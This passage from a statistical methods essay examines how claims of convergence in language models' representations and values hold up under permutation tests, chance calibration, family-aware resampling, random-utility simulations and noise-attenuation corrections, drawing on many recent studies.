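The clearest case of retesting a convergence claim by permutation concerns internal representations rather than values. A representation is the list of numbers that a neural network computes for an input, such as a sentence or a picture. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks' representations grow more alike as the networks improve, even when one processes text and the other images. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that part of the apparent convergence came from the networks' size.

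The researchers used 1,024 pictures with matching texts. They ran the texts through a language model and the pictures through a vision model, then measured whether both models treated the same items as similar. One of their measures, centred kernel alignment (CKA), is global because it compares the similarities among all items at once. Another, mutual nearest neighbours, is local. It lists the ten items closest to each item in each model and takes the share that appears on both lists.

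A wider network computes more numbers per item, and this raises CKA by itself. Gröger and colleagues proved that the raw overlap between two independent representations has a nonzero average that grows with their widths. For pure noise with d numbers for each of n items, their derivation implies a chance CKA of roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, that is 0.2 at a width of 256 and 0.8 at a width of 4,096. Real representations are more structured than noise, but width still affects their chance scores. When the researchers compared image networks of different widths on the same pictures, the score a pair needed to beat chance rose with width (correlation 0.88). The local measure has a chance level of k/(n − 1) for k neighbours, whatever the width. Here that is 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

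Depth also inflates the scores. Each layer of a network has its own representation, and researchers commonly compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Comparing two 12-layer networks this way gives 144 chances for a high score, while comparing two 40-layer networks gives 1,600. Larger networks tend to be wider and deeper, so unrelated networks would seem to converge as they grew.

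Recomputing the maximum in every shuffle corrects for depth. Gröger and colleagues reordered the items in the same way for all layers of one model, recalculated the score for every pair of layers, and took the highest. They then compared the real maximum with these shuffled maxima. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still left scores inflated.

The rule applies to any result that a researcher selects because it is high. If a paper highlights the most similar pair among 20 models, each shuffle should also select the most similar of its 190 pairs. *Same Evidence, Different Target* applies the rule by repeating its whole procedure for choosing a setting in every permutation.

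To report how far a score exceeds chance, Gröger and colleagues defined a calibrated score:

calibrated score = max[ (s − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0 ]

Here s is the observed score and s_max is the highest possible score, usually 1. The threshold τ is the cutoff for the top 5% of the shuffled and real scores together. With 200 shuffles, it is the 191st of 201 scores in ascending order. The formula resembles the general correction (S − c)/(1 − c), but it subtracts a high percentile of the chance scores instead of their average, so any score that fails the test becomes zero. If s is 0.85, the calibrated score is 0.25 when τ is 0.80 and 0.83 when τ is 0.10.

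The researchers applied this to 204 pairs of language and vision models. For each measure, they correlated similarity with the language model's capability before and after calibration:

| Measure | What it compares | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Similarities among all items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | The same, with a formula to reduce bias | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall shape, after rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
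| Mutual nearest neighbours | Each item's ten closest items | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Global convergence largely disappeared, but local agreement remained. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks increasingly agree on which items are close to each other, though not on the distances between them.

Correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 are still well above zero, so "largely" is the right word. The 204 pairs also involve only 12 language models from three families, a small sample for a trend with capability. The p-values could not distinguish the two kinds of measure, because all 204 pairs beat the shuffles on both, mostly with the lowest p-value that 500 shuffles allow. The measures differed only in how large the calibrated scores were and whether they rose with capability.

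You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, dispute the contrast between local and global. Using the same calibration, they built a global measure that ignores distances. They connected all the items in each model by the shortest possible network of links and counted the links that two models shared. Agreement on this measure remained after calibration and generally grew with model size. When they also required the lengths of the links to match, agreement weakened and the trend with model size flattened. The same happened with nearest neighbours. On this account, the networks converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, and much less on how far apart they are.

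When comparing values, a trend in raw scores can appear without any convergence if the chance level changes with capability. This happens with cosine similarity when stronger models' ratings cluster around 4. The width problem itself does not directly apply to values, because a utility vector has one number per outcome and the expected correlation between unrelated vectors is zero.

### When centring removes the convergence

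Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) used a developer shuffle in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* and found almost nothing. They studied capabilities, not values, using ratings from LM Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. For each date, they took the ratings of every developer's top model in eight categories, including maths, coding and creative writing. They then subtracted the developer's overall strength and the category's average, which left a profile of relative strengths and weaknesses.

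The mean cosine similarity between developers' profiles was −0.048, compared with −0.051 after the researchers shuffled developers within each category. A paired t-test gave p < 0.001, but the researchers call the difference negligible, and 0.003 is clearly small on a scale from −1 to 1. The p-value is also somewhat doubtful, because the t-test assumes independent observations and the same developers appear in many pairs and on many dates.

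It may seem odd that both averages are negative, but centring explains it. Subtracting the category averages makes the N developers' profiles sum to zero in every category. The squared length of that sum must also be zero:

0 = Σ|rᵢ|² + Σ rᵢ·rⱼ (second sum over all i ≠ j)

If every profile r has the same length L, and c̄ is the mean cosine, this becomes 0 = NL² + N(N − 1)L²c̄, which gives:

c̄ = −1/(N − 1)

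With two developers, each profile is the negative of the other and the cosine is −1. With 21 developers, the mean cosine is −0.05. A count of 21 is consistent with the study, in which 14 developers appear in every quarter and 59 organisations appear at some point. The shuffle moves numbers around within a category, so the sums stay at zero, which makes the null average negative too. Real profiles differ in length, which pulls the mean slightly towards zero and might account for the remaining difference of 0.003.

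The mean cosine had little room to change. If every developer had the same strengths and weaknesses, the category averages would absorb them and leave no common profile to find, so the mean is poor evidence against convergence across all developers. The pattern of individual pairs is more informative. Google's and Meta's models were both relatively strong in creative writing and weak in coding and maths, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's belonged to a different cluster, with strengths in following instructions and handling long queries.

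Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) ran into the same problem with exam questions in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Their null model estimates each question's difficulty from the models in the roster, and they measured how correlated the models' answers remained after accounting for difficulty. With only OpenAI models in the roster, the remaining correlations were little more than noise, because the null model had attributed the models' shared successes and failures to easy and hard questions. As the researchers added other developers' models, the OpenAI models began to look correlated with one another. Jo and colleagues conclude that monoculture is hard to measure in exactly the cases where it exists.

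For values, this means that subtracting each outcome's average across models is safe for finding clusters, but it removes whatever all the models share. A researcher testing for universal convergence has to take that average from somewhere else, such as a human sample.

### Rosters full of relatives

Many studies include several sizes or versions of one model. Some models also share base weights because one developer fine-tuned another's published model, and some were trained on another model's outputs (distillation). Models related in these ways can agree because of their shared origins rather than because independent developers arrived at the same values.

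One way to see the cost is to estimate how many independent models remain. For families of m models whose members correlate at ρ, a standard formula for clustered samples gives:

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Twenty models in five families of four count as about six independent models if the correlation within families is ρ = 0.8, and as five if ρ = 1.

*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) shows that a correlation across models can lose its significance when scores are shuffled only within model families. It tests whether measures of a model's internals predict its transfer scores, using 21 models. One measure, ANC, had a correlation of 0.84 with the scores, with p = 0.0001 when the researchers shuffled scores freely across models but p = 0.405 when they shuffled only within families. Nearly all of the evidence had come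 from differences between families. A second measure, ILO, had a similar correlation of 0.90 and was significant in both tests (p = 0.0001 and p = 0.014).

The within-family shuffle is strict, perhaps too strict. It ignores differences between families, which can be real evidence. It also allows fewer arrangements, and families with one member contribute nothing. A high p-value therefore means that the association has no clear support within families, but it doesn't show that the association is false.

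Resampling by family keeps the differences between families. The researcher draws whole families at random, with replacement, and recalculates the average similarity between models from different families each time. The spread of the results shows how much the average depends on which families were in the study. If a family is drawn twice, the researcher must leave out pairs between its two copies, since a model's similarity to itself is 1.

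Leaving out one model family at a time is simpler and often more revealing. The six highest scorers in Mazeika and colleagues' grid form 11 pairs from different developers, and nine of those include a Llama model. Without Llama, only two pairs remain, both between a version of GPT-4o and the same Qwen model. The part of the grid that best supports convergence could therefore mostly reflect the Llama models.

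The whole grid has only four developers. If each were treated as a single unit, shuffling a label such as "more capable" among them would give at most 24 arrangements. A study with ten providers, such as that of Wang and colleagues, allows far more arrangements.

Models with different family names can still be related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) detects shared ancestry from the weights. The order of the hidden units inside a network is arbitrary, and common training methods treat all orders alike. If two models were trained independently, shuffling the units of one should not systematically change how well the two match. If the real order matches much better than the shuffled ones, the models are probably related. The method needs access to the weights, and it should not detect the link between two models if one started from its own random weights and learned from the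 other's outputs.

For closed models, researchers must rely on outputs. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) compares a model's outputs with those of several candidate ancestors and shuffles the distances among the candidates within each prompt. A low p-value is evidence that the candidates are not all equally close to the model. Using such a test to account for shared ancestry in a study of values risks circularity, because two models whose outputs have converged would also look related. Using prompts unrelated to values would reduce that risk.

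### Almost any two respondents pass an item shuffle

The main limit of the item shuffle is that even weak correlations can pass it. With 500 independent items, any correlation above about 0.07 is significant at the 5% level.

Suppose 25 of 500 outcomes are disasters. Two respondents both place the disasters three standard deviations below everything else, and their preferences are otherwise unrelated. Their correlation is about 0.30, which is more than six standard deviations above chance, so p will almost certainly be as low as the formula allows, even with thousands of shuffles. Yet the two respondents share only a dislike of disasters, as would nearly anyone who understands the questions.

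An untrained network can pass a permutation test because it processes the same inputs as the trained networks, and those inputs have structure of their own. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, every comparison between networks scored higher than all 1,000 of its shuffles, including comparisons with an untrained network. The researchers therefore also checked whether trained networks scored clearly higher than the untrained one, which is a much harder standard to meet.

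## Simulated agents with random preferences

In a random-utility baseline, the researcher simulates agents with random preferences and puts them through the whole measurement, whereas an item shuffle starts from utilities the researcher has already fitted. If two simulated agents appear similar, the similarity must come from the method or from chance, because their preferences are unrelated.

### Building the baseline

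To test the similarity score of two models, a researcher can follow these steps:

1. For each of two simulated agents, draw a utility at random for every outcome.
2. Give the agents the same noise as the real models, along with any habits the models have, such as favouring the first option.
3. Put the agents through the same comparisons, with the same rule for choosing pairs and the same number of repeats.
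4. Fit the same statistical model to their answers.
5. Compute the similarity between the two fitted utility vectors.
6. Repeat with new agents, perhaps 1,000 times, and count how often their similarity reaches the real models' score.

For each pair of outcomes, the researcher uses the Thurstonian formula to turn the agent's utilities into a probability of choosing the first outcome, then draws simulated answers with that probability. The fitting program receives only these answers, as it would with a real model.

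If the procedure treats all outcomes alike, unrelated agents have an average correlation of zero, the same as in a shuffle. The simulation is worth the extra work when the procedure might bias both agents towards the same outcomes. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the first-listed name in 82% of comparisons. Suppose two unrelated models share that habit, and a study of 500 outcomes shows each outcome in 36 pairs, with every pair in the same order for both models. Some outcomes will be listed first more often by chance, and both models will favour them. If the models' preferences are otherwise firm, their win rates will correlate at about 0.20. Any correlation above about 0.07 would be significant under a shuffle, so this one would be mistaken for convergence. Simulated agents with the same habit would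 also correlate at about 0.20, which shows that the habit alone can explain the result. Asking about every pair in both orders removes the problem.

Adaptive sampling, which uses earlier answers to choose the next pairs, can also distort results. Jee and Shaw (2026) used it in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* to rank 200 films for each of eight models. They acknowledge that films that did well early received more comparisons, but cite the agreement between five separate runs as reassurance, with average Spearman correlations of 0.83 to 0.93. However, a bias that recurs in every run would not lower this agreement. Simulated agents allow a more direct check, because the researcher knows their true preferences and can compare the fitted ranking with them.

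Simulations have exposed a similar problem in educational testing, where examiners can grade essays by judging which of two is better. Bramley showed in 2015 that adaptive pairing can inflate the usual estimate of the scores' reliability, according to *Parameter estimation in Comparative Judgement* (2024).

When measuring similarity between models, it matters whose answers are used to choose the pairs. If each model's pairs depend only on its own answers, unrelated agents have an average correlation of zero. If one model's answers determine the pairs for every model, most comparisons will be between neighbours in that model's ranking. Small errors in another model's fitted utilities can then build up along this ranking and produce a sizeable correlation, positive or negative. The average is still zero, but the correlations vary more than a shuffle would suggest.

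### Random preferences and random answers

A random-utility agent has preferences, which happen to be random. A random-choice agent has none, and each of its answers is a coin flip.

Coin-flipping agents and agents with firm random preferences can give very different chance levels. Over many repeats, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two coin-flipping agents is close to 0, while the divergence between two agents with firm random preferences averages 0.5. Random preferences are the right baseline for testing whether two models' values are alike, while coin flips are better for testing whether a model has any stable preferences to compare.

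Economists use "random utility model" for any model in which respondents compare scores with random noise added, such as the Thurstonian model. The term is confusing because the underlying scores need not be random.

Economists have long used random choice to test whether people's decisions are consistent. If someone picks x when y is available, and later picks y when x is available, no strict ranking explains both choices. One common measure, the critical cost efficiency index, is based on how far a researcher must shrink the budgets in the data to remove these contradictions. A score of 1 means there are none.

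Language models often score close to 1. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), four models averaged between 0.953 and 1.000, significantly higher than the scores of 100 simulated agents that allocated their budgets at random. GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in a 2023 study, but *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that that study's tasks involved only two goods and relatively few budgets, which left less room for contradictions than richer tasks would.

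### A consistency test of 39 models

Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, gave 39 models a much harder task. He collected the answers in October 2024, so the models are now old. They rated their agreement with five statements from 0 to 5. One statement was that it is morally acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm. Each model rated the statements freely in the first round, then chose a complete set of five ratings from a menu of 100 in each of the other 160 rounds. The menus forced trade-offs. On some, every option's ratings added up to 12 with one statement counted twice, so agreeing more with one statement meant agreeing less with others.

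For each model, Seror generated 1,000 datasets by picking at random from the same menus and checked how many were at least as consistent as the model's answers. Random choice was a realistic null. One Mistral model described its answer as "just a random selection", and several models always chose Option 1, which amounts to picking at random because the menus were random.

Seven models passed at the 5% level, where about two would pass by chance. If the tests were independent, seven or more would pass by chance only about 0.3% of the time, so at least some of these models probably had fairly stable preferences. But passing had little to do with capability. Llama 3.2 1B passed, while Llama 3.1 405B, about 400 times larger, was less consistent than 88% of its randomised datasets. Five models were less consistent than 95% of theirs, also more than expected by chance, which suggests that uniform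 random choice doesn't fully describe how inconsistent models behave.

The seven models' consistency scores were only 0.33 to 0.42. Seror attributes this partly to the menus, which often left out the option a consistent model would have chosen.

Seror also estimated each model's ideal ratings from its choices. The estimates for the seven models ranged from 2.2 to 3.06, close to the midpoint of 2.5, and Seror took this as a sign of uniformity. But the menus were nearly symmetrical around the midpoint, so choosing at random would also produce estimates near 2.5. Llama 3.2 1B rated all five statements 0 when it could answer freely, yet its estimated ideals were between 2.2 and 2.8. Seror suggests that the model may have censored its free answers, but near-random choices from the menus would produce the same gap.

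### A similarity network without a chance level

Seror then measured how similar the seven models were to one another. He drew 20 rounds from each model, pooled them, and looked for the largest group of models whose combined choices were consistent enough to come from a single set of preferences. He removed that group and repeated the search until every model had a group. The similarity of two models is the share of 500 such draws in which they landed in the same group.

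The shares run from 24% to 48%. Seror reports an average of 30%, but the 21 pairs in his table average 35%. Including each model's similarity to itself and counting it as zero would give 30%. He interprets the network as evidence of a shared core of moral reasoning, which he thinks probably comes from the training data.

The paper does not give the share expected from unrelated agents, which could be high. If the procedure divides seven models into groups of four, two and one, seven of the 21 pairs (33%) share a group, whichever models are in each group. The average therefore depends entirely on the group sizes, which depend on how strict the consistency requirement is. Seror set this requirement at 0.333, the lowest score among the seven models. A looser requirement would have produced larger groups and a higher average from the same answers.

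A suitable baseline would use seven simulated agents with random ideal ratings and about the same consistency as the real models. They would choose from the same menus and go through the same grouping procedure. If they also averaged 35%, there would be no evidence of a shared core.

Differences between pairs are more informative than the average. Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen1.5 110B shared a group with one another in 48% of draws, while Llama 3.2 1B shared a group with other models in only 24–31%. But Llama 3.2 1B also had the lowest consistency score, and a model with inconsistent answers is harder to group with other models.

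Seror's use of only seven models is a further concern. *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences* (2025) tests a similar method on simulated consumers, comparing how similar agents are within and across types. With 25 agents, the method was so fragile that the particular mix of agents could reverse the result.

### Hidden rankings and preference cycles

*Bouba Beats Kiki* shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. The researchers had five models choose from pairs of numbers, baby names or invented city names, then looked for features that the winners shared. The larger number won 70–79% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers then generated 25,000 random rankings of the items to find out how far such a figure could stray from 50% by chance. They used each ranking to pick winners from the same pairs and recorded how often each feature won. In three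 sample rankings, the larger number won 48%, 55% and 41% of the time.

Coin flips would have been much too weak a baseline because they treat repeated questions as independent. Each model answered 20,000 questions about numbers, but these covered only 200 pairs, and a model with a stable ranking tends to give the same answer each time a pair comes up. If every answer were a coin flip, the larger number's win rate would have a standard deviation of only 0.35 percentage points, and 51% would look significant. With random rankings, the standard deviation is about 4 points. The preference for larger numbers is far beyond chance even against this baseline, though a win rate of 55% would not have been.

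The researchers used coin flips to test whether the choices followed any ranking. They looked for the ranking that fitted the most choices and counted the choices that went against it. When the options were numbers, between 0.2% and about a third of choices went against the ranking, depending on the prompt, and every prompt gave more consistent answers than coin flips. The most consistent prompt asked which number the model "would put first", which the model apparently took as a request to sort them, so high consistency is weak evidence of a preference.

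In their film study, Jee and Shaw counted cycles, in which a model prefers film A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices produce cycles 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes for three films are cycles. Jee and Shaw also simulated agents with stable preferences, fitted to each model, that answered with the randomness the Bradley–Terry model assumes. These agents produced cycles 16.1–19.9% of the time, compared with only 3.8–12.7% for the real models.

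The models were probably more orderly than the simulated agents because Jee and Shaw set the temperature to 0, which makes a model's answers nearly deterministic. The models gave the same answer to a repeated question at least 96% of the time on average. The simulated agents drew a new random answer each time, so they were too noisy. In a similarity baseline, this mistake would distort Jensen–Shannon divergence but hardly affect the average correlation between unrelated agents.

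The remaining cycles are unlikely to come from random answers, because the models almost always gave the same answer when asked the same question again. Since the order of the two films was random, some cycles may occur because a model favors the film in one position. Others may mean that a model has no single ranking of the films.

### Models with more than one ordering

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this possibility in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and pedestrians whom a self-driving car might hit. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair in both orders with four versions of the prompt.

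The null model is a single ordering with random noise, which can follow any distribution as long as it is independent and identically distributed across items. Under this model, if i usually beats j and j usually beats k, then i must beat k at least as often as the larger of those two rates. If i beats j 70% of the time and j beats k 80% of the time, i should beat k at least 80% of the time. If the observed rate is 60%, the shortfall is 20 percentage points.

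Real answers will show some shortfalls because each rate comes from a limited number of answers. To estimate how many, Chawla and colleagues ordered the items by average win rate. They fitted a curve in which a larger gap between two items never lowers the better one's chance of winning, and used it to simulate 1,000 datasets. The models' average shortfall was larger than in the simulations for nearly every combination of model and task. This was still true when the researchers looked at one prompt and one presentation order at a time.

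The excess varied widely. It was about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the self-driving dilemmas, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, which is negligible though statistically significant.

Chawla and colleagues present the result as a challenge to the Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering*, but that model can produce such shortfalls with a single ordering because it gives each outcome its own variance. An outcome with a very large variance might beat a close rival 51% of the time and a much worse outcome only 63% of the time, even if the rival beats the worse outcome almost every time. The model cannot produce true cycles, however, and Chawla and colleagues found some. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

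The study's explanation is that a model switches between several orderings, each internally consistent. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) counts such mixtures as random utility models, so under that definition the study rejects only the single-ordering kind. A mixture often predicted held-out answers better than a single ordering, with the largest gains on half-lives and the self-driving dilemmas.

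Similarity scores usually compare models' average preferences, which can misrepresent how much their values converge. Suppose one model follows a certain ranking 60% of the time and its exact reverse 40% of the time, and another model does the opposite. Their average rankings have a correlation of −1, although both models use the same two rankings. A model that always follows the first ranking would have the same average ranking as the 60–40 model, but the 60–40 model would give the opposite answer 40% of the time.

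In the self-driving dilemmas, Chawla and colleagues found that Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B agreed on average, although some of their component orderings disagreed. DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B disagreed on average but had some similar component orderings.

Some of the components may not be values, since several models also needed more than one ordering for questions of fact. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among 50 US cities by population in two components and 41st in its main one, which looks more like confusion than values. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell several orderings apart from noise that is correlated across comparisons.

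### Why rankings agree most at the top and bottom

Simulated rankings can also test claims about where models agree. In *Same Voice, Different Lab*, Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026) studied nine models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast. They told each model to adopt one of two traits without naming its choice, and another language model judged which trait it had shown. About 10,000 of these choices per model produced a ranking of 144 traits. The average Spearman correlation between models was 0.763. Correlations between unrelated rankings of this length have a standard deviation of 0.08, so the models share much of their ordering.

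The researchers also measured how much each trait's rank varied across the nine models. Ranks varied least for traits near the top, such as "structured", and most for those in the middle, such as "poetic". They concluded that models develop distinct personalities in the middle traits.

But ranks would show this pattern even if models disagreed equally about every trait. In *Modeling the variability of rankings*, Hall and Miller (2010) explain that scores tend to be far apart at the extremes and close together in the middle, so the same change in score moves a middle item past many more items. For example, Harvard ranked first in one set of university rankings every year from 2005 to 2008, while New York University moved between 40th and 56th. If trait scores follow a bell curve, lowering a score by half a standard deviation moves a trait from 72nd to about 100th, but from 3rd only to about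 10th. Traits near the top also have little room to rise, which limits how much their ranks can vary.

A simulation can show how much of the pattern this explains. In it, each trait has one score that all nine models share, plus a separate random deviation for each model. Both are normally distributed, and the deviations have the same spread for every trait. A correlation of 0.78 between two models' scores reproduces the observed Spearman correlation of 0.763. The table compares the standard deviations of ranks expected from this simulation with the observed values.

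| Average rank of trait | Expected from simulated rankings | Krishna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | about 10 | 9.2 |
| 21–50 | about 19 | 18.5 |
| 51–100 | about 22 | 22.5 |
| 101–144 | about 15 | 15.7 |

Simulated agents that share an underlying ordering and disagree equally about every trait reproduce almost the whole pattern. The shared ordering is essential, because nine unrelated rankings would give nearly the same standard deviation for the top 20 traits (about 36) as for the middle ones (about 40).

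The simulation also accounts for most of the difference in spread between the top and bottom groups. The bottom group has 44 traits and the top group has 20, so the bottom group reaches further into the middle. In the simulation, groups of equal size would have the same spread. Krishna and colleagues saw the larger spread at the bottom as support for the idea that training is better at amplifying traits than at suppressing them.

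Some disagreements are larger than the simulation predicts. In the simulation, usually at most one trait has a standard deviation above 34, but three do in the real data: "poetic" (36.8), "contemplative" (34.9) and "simplistic" (34.4). These are better evidence of distinct personalities than the average for the middle group.

The simulation takes the correlation of 0.763 as given, so it cannot show where the agreement came from. The judge could have produced part of it. If the judge tends to see "structured" in any well-organised answer, all nine models will seem to prefer that trait. To measure this effect, the researchers could assign one trait of each pair at random, have the models write in that style, and send the answers to the same judge. The models' choices could not explain any agreement between the resulting rankings.

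## Measurement noise and the apparent trend with model size

Measurement noise makes two models look less alike than they are. If larger models answer more consistently than smaller ones, similarity scores will rise with model size even when the models' values are no closer together.

### How noise lowers a correlation

Suppose each measured utility X is the sum of a stable value T and an error e that changes from one measurement to the next. The reliability of the measurement, ρ, is the share of its variance across outcomes that comes from the stable values:

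ρ = Var(T) / [Var(T) + Var(e)]

Now take two models, A and B, whose errors are unrelated to each other and to the stable values. On average the errors add nothing to the covariance between the two models, but they do add to each model's variance, which becomes Var(T)/ρ. A correlation is a covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances, so:

r_observed = r_true × √(ρ_A × ρ_B)

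The psychologist Charles Spearman published this attenuation formula in 1904. Its square-root term is the noise ceiling, the score that two models with identical stable values would reach on average.

In the example below, the true correlation between any two models is 0.7. Small models have a reliability of 0.4 and large ones 0.95.

| Pair | Noise ceiling | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two small models | 0.40 | 0.28 |
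| One small and one large | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Two large models | 0.95 | 0.67 |

On a heat map sorted by model size, similarity would rise steadily toward the corner that compares the largest models with each other, even though the models' values have not converged. The spread of utilities among similar models would also shrink with size. If every model's utilities have a standard deviation of 1 and r is the correlation between models, the typical spread is about √(1 − r), which falls from 0.85 for the small models to 0.58 for the large ones.

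Subtracting a chance level does not fix this. The calibration that Gröger and colleagues used removes the similarity that unrelated models would show, which here averages zero at every size. The heat map is also not enough to identify the cause, because the same three numbers could arise if small models were measured perfectly but shared less of a common set of preferences. Distinguishing the two explanations requires a separate estimate of reliability.

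Noise has an even larger effect on strict counts of agreement. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight models a survey about human nature, knowledge and reality ten times each. On around half of the 119 positions, either every model endorsed the position every time or none ever did. Even if each model endorsed a position 98% of the time, all 80 answers would match only about 20% of the time.

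### Estimating reliability from split halves

A researcher who has 20 answers about each pair of outcomes can estimate a model's reliability as follows:

1. Randomly divide the answers about each pair into two halves, with the same balance of A-first and B-first prompts.
2. Fit a utility vector to each half.
3. Correlate the two vectors.
4. Repeat with other random splits and average the correlations, h.
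5. Convert h into the reliability of the full data with the Spearman–Brown formula, ρ = 2h/(1 + h).

The last step is needed because each half has only half the answers, which makes it noisier than the whole. A split-half correlation of 0.25 gives a reliability of 0.40, and one of 0.905 gives 0.95. More generally, if one measurement has reliability ρ₁, the average of K measurements has reliability Kρ₁/[1 + (K − 1)ρ₁]. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses the split-half method on people's ratings of how authentic images look.

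Dividing an observed correlation by the noise ceiling gives an estimate of the true correlation. In the example, 0.28/0.40 and 0.665/0.95 both equal 0.7. With real data the estimate can be far off, because a small error in a low reliability has a large effect on the result. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) applied this correction to the correlation between two scores of how difficult images are for a neural network to learn. They did this separately for 100 image categories of about 500 images each, and in 70 of them the corrected correlation fell outside the possible range of −1 to 1. The most extreme was about 24,000.

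Li and Ni propose correcting a correlation for measurement noise only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper end of their plausible range. They simulated this rule with a true correlation of 0.4 and reliabilities of 0.2. With 50 items, the rule led to no correction in 87% of runs. With 500 items, it usually led to a correction and reduced the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. In a study of values, the items are outcomes or questions, so a short questionnaire with noisy answers will rarely meet the rule's condition for correction.

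The formula also assumes that the two models' errors are unrelated. If both models tended to favour the first option, this assumption would fail and the observed correlation would rise. Li and Ni found that errors in their two scores correlated at 0.28 when both came from the same training run. In a simulation, an error correlation of 0.3 added 0.15 to the estimate.

### A null model for the trend

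The February 2025 study by Mazeika and colleagues meets the main condition for a false trend, because more capable models expressed preferences more confidently and contradicted themselves less. The probability of a preference cycle fell below 1% in the largest models.

Random variation between repeated answers is unlikely to explain much of the convergence result, because the study collected so many answers. Each model gave roughly 720 answers about each outcome, spread over about 36 pairs. If those answers were independent, the standard error of an outcome's win rate would be at most 1.9 percentage points. Reliability would then be as low as 0.4 only if the true win rates had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points across outcomes, which is close to choosing at random.

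Wording is harder to rule out as a source of noise. The 20 answers about each pair came from prompts that differed only in the order of the options, so more repeats would not average out a model's quirks in reading a particular phrase. If small models have more such quirks, their similarity scores will be too low, and comparing split halves of the data will detect this only if the halves use different wordings.

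A null model for the trend keeps the true similarity constant and lets only reliability change:

1. Estimate every model's reliability, ρᵢ.
2. Estimate one true correlation, r, for the whole roster.
3. Draw a shared set of utilities g, a separate set hᵢ for each model, and noise eᵢ, all with mean 0 and variance 1.
4. Give each model the true utilities uᵢ = √r · g + √(1 − r) · hᵢ and the measured utilities xᵢ = √ρᵢ · uᵢ + √(1 − ρᵢ) · eᵢ.
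5. Calculate the trend with capability exactly as in the real study, including any grouping of neighbouring models.
6. Repeat perhaps 1,000 times and count how often the simulated trend is at least as steep as the real one.

The simulation tests whether similarity rises faster than reliability can explain. Shuffling capability scores can't test this, because a trend caused entirely by noise would still pass. Suppose two small models correlate at 0.28, as before, but two large ones correlate at 0.80. Noise alone accounts for a rise to 0.67. After correction for noise, the correlation rises from 0.70 to 0.84, so about three-quarters of the apparent rise came from noise and the rest from convergence.

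Researchers can't infer a model's reliability from its size, so they have to measure it. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) put ten questions from international values surveys to 12 models, varying the random seed and the system prompt. They added the standard deviations from these two sources and divided the sum by the standard deviation between models' average answers. The median ratio was 1.14 for GPT-4o and zero for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. This may be because larger models reword their answers in ways that the scoring program counts as different, but Nguyen and Ahmad have no direct evidence for this.

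The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, so noise often exceeded the differences between models. But this is weak evidence for or against convergence. If all 12 models held identical values, the differences between them would be tiny and the ratio would be high.

Refusals need to be treated separately from answers. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer questions about homosexuality and abortion under all 30 system prompts. Nguyen and Ahmad excluded those questions for that model because counting a constant refusal as a constant answer would have made the model look perfectly reliable.

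### Models that may have no values to compare

The attenuation formula assumes that a model's noisy answers reflect a stable underlying value. A defender of the convergence claim can reply that a model with no stable answers has no values to compare. On this view, correcting a correlation of 0.28 between two small models to 0.7 would attribute preferences to them that neither has. Mazeika and colleagues interpret growing consistency as the emergence of values, which would make that consistency part of what the convergence claim describes.

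There is some evidence that many forced choices express weak preferences or none. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to choose between pairs of values such as truthfulness and privacy, but also let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". These neutral answers made up between 48% and 100% of responses, depending on the model. A neutral answer doesn't prove that a model has no values, because "depends" can be a considered answer to a hard question.

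The reply is persuasive for models whose answers are close to random. It also changes the claim from models' values moving closer together to models acquiring similar values. If models only become more consistent, measured similarity will level off at the true correlation, 0.7 in the example, whereas if their values are also moving together, it will keep rising after reliability has reached its limit. A study could therefore look for the trend only among models with reliabilities above 0.9, where further gains in consistency can raise a similarity score by at most 11%.

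Mahajan and colleagues also show that a trend with capability can depend on the answers a prompt allows. They compared each model's stated ranking of 16 values with the ranking implied by its choices in dilemmas. When neutral answers were allowed only for the stated ranking, the two rankings matched better in more capable models (a correlation of 0.58 across 16 models). When neutral answers were allowed for both rankings or for neither, there was no significant trend. The study measured each model's agreement with itself, but agreement between models could be just as sensitive to the protocol.

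### One model asked in five ways

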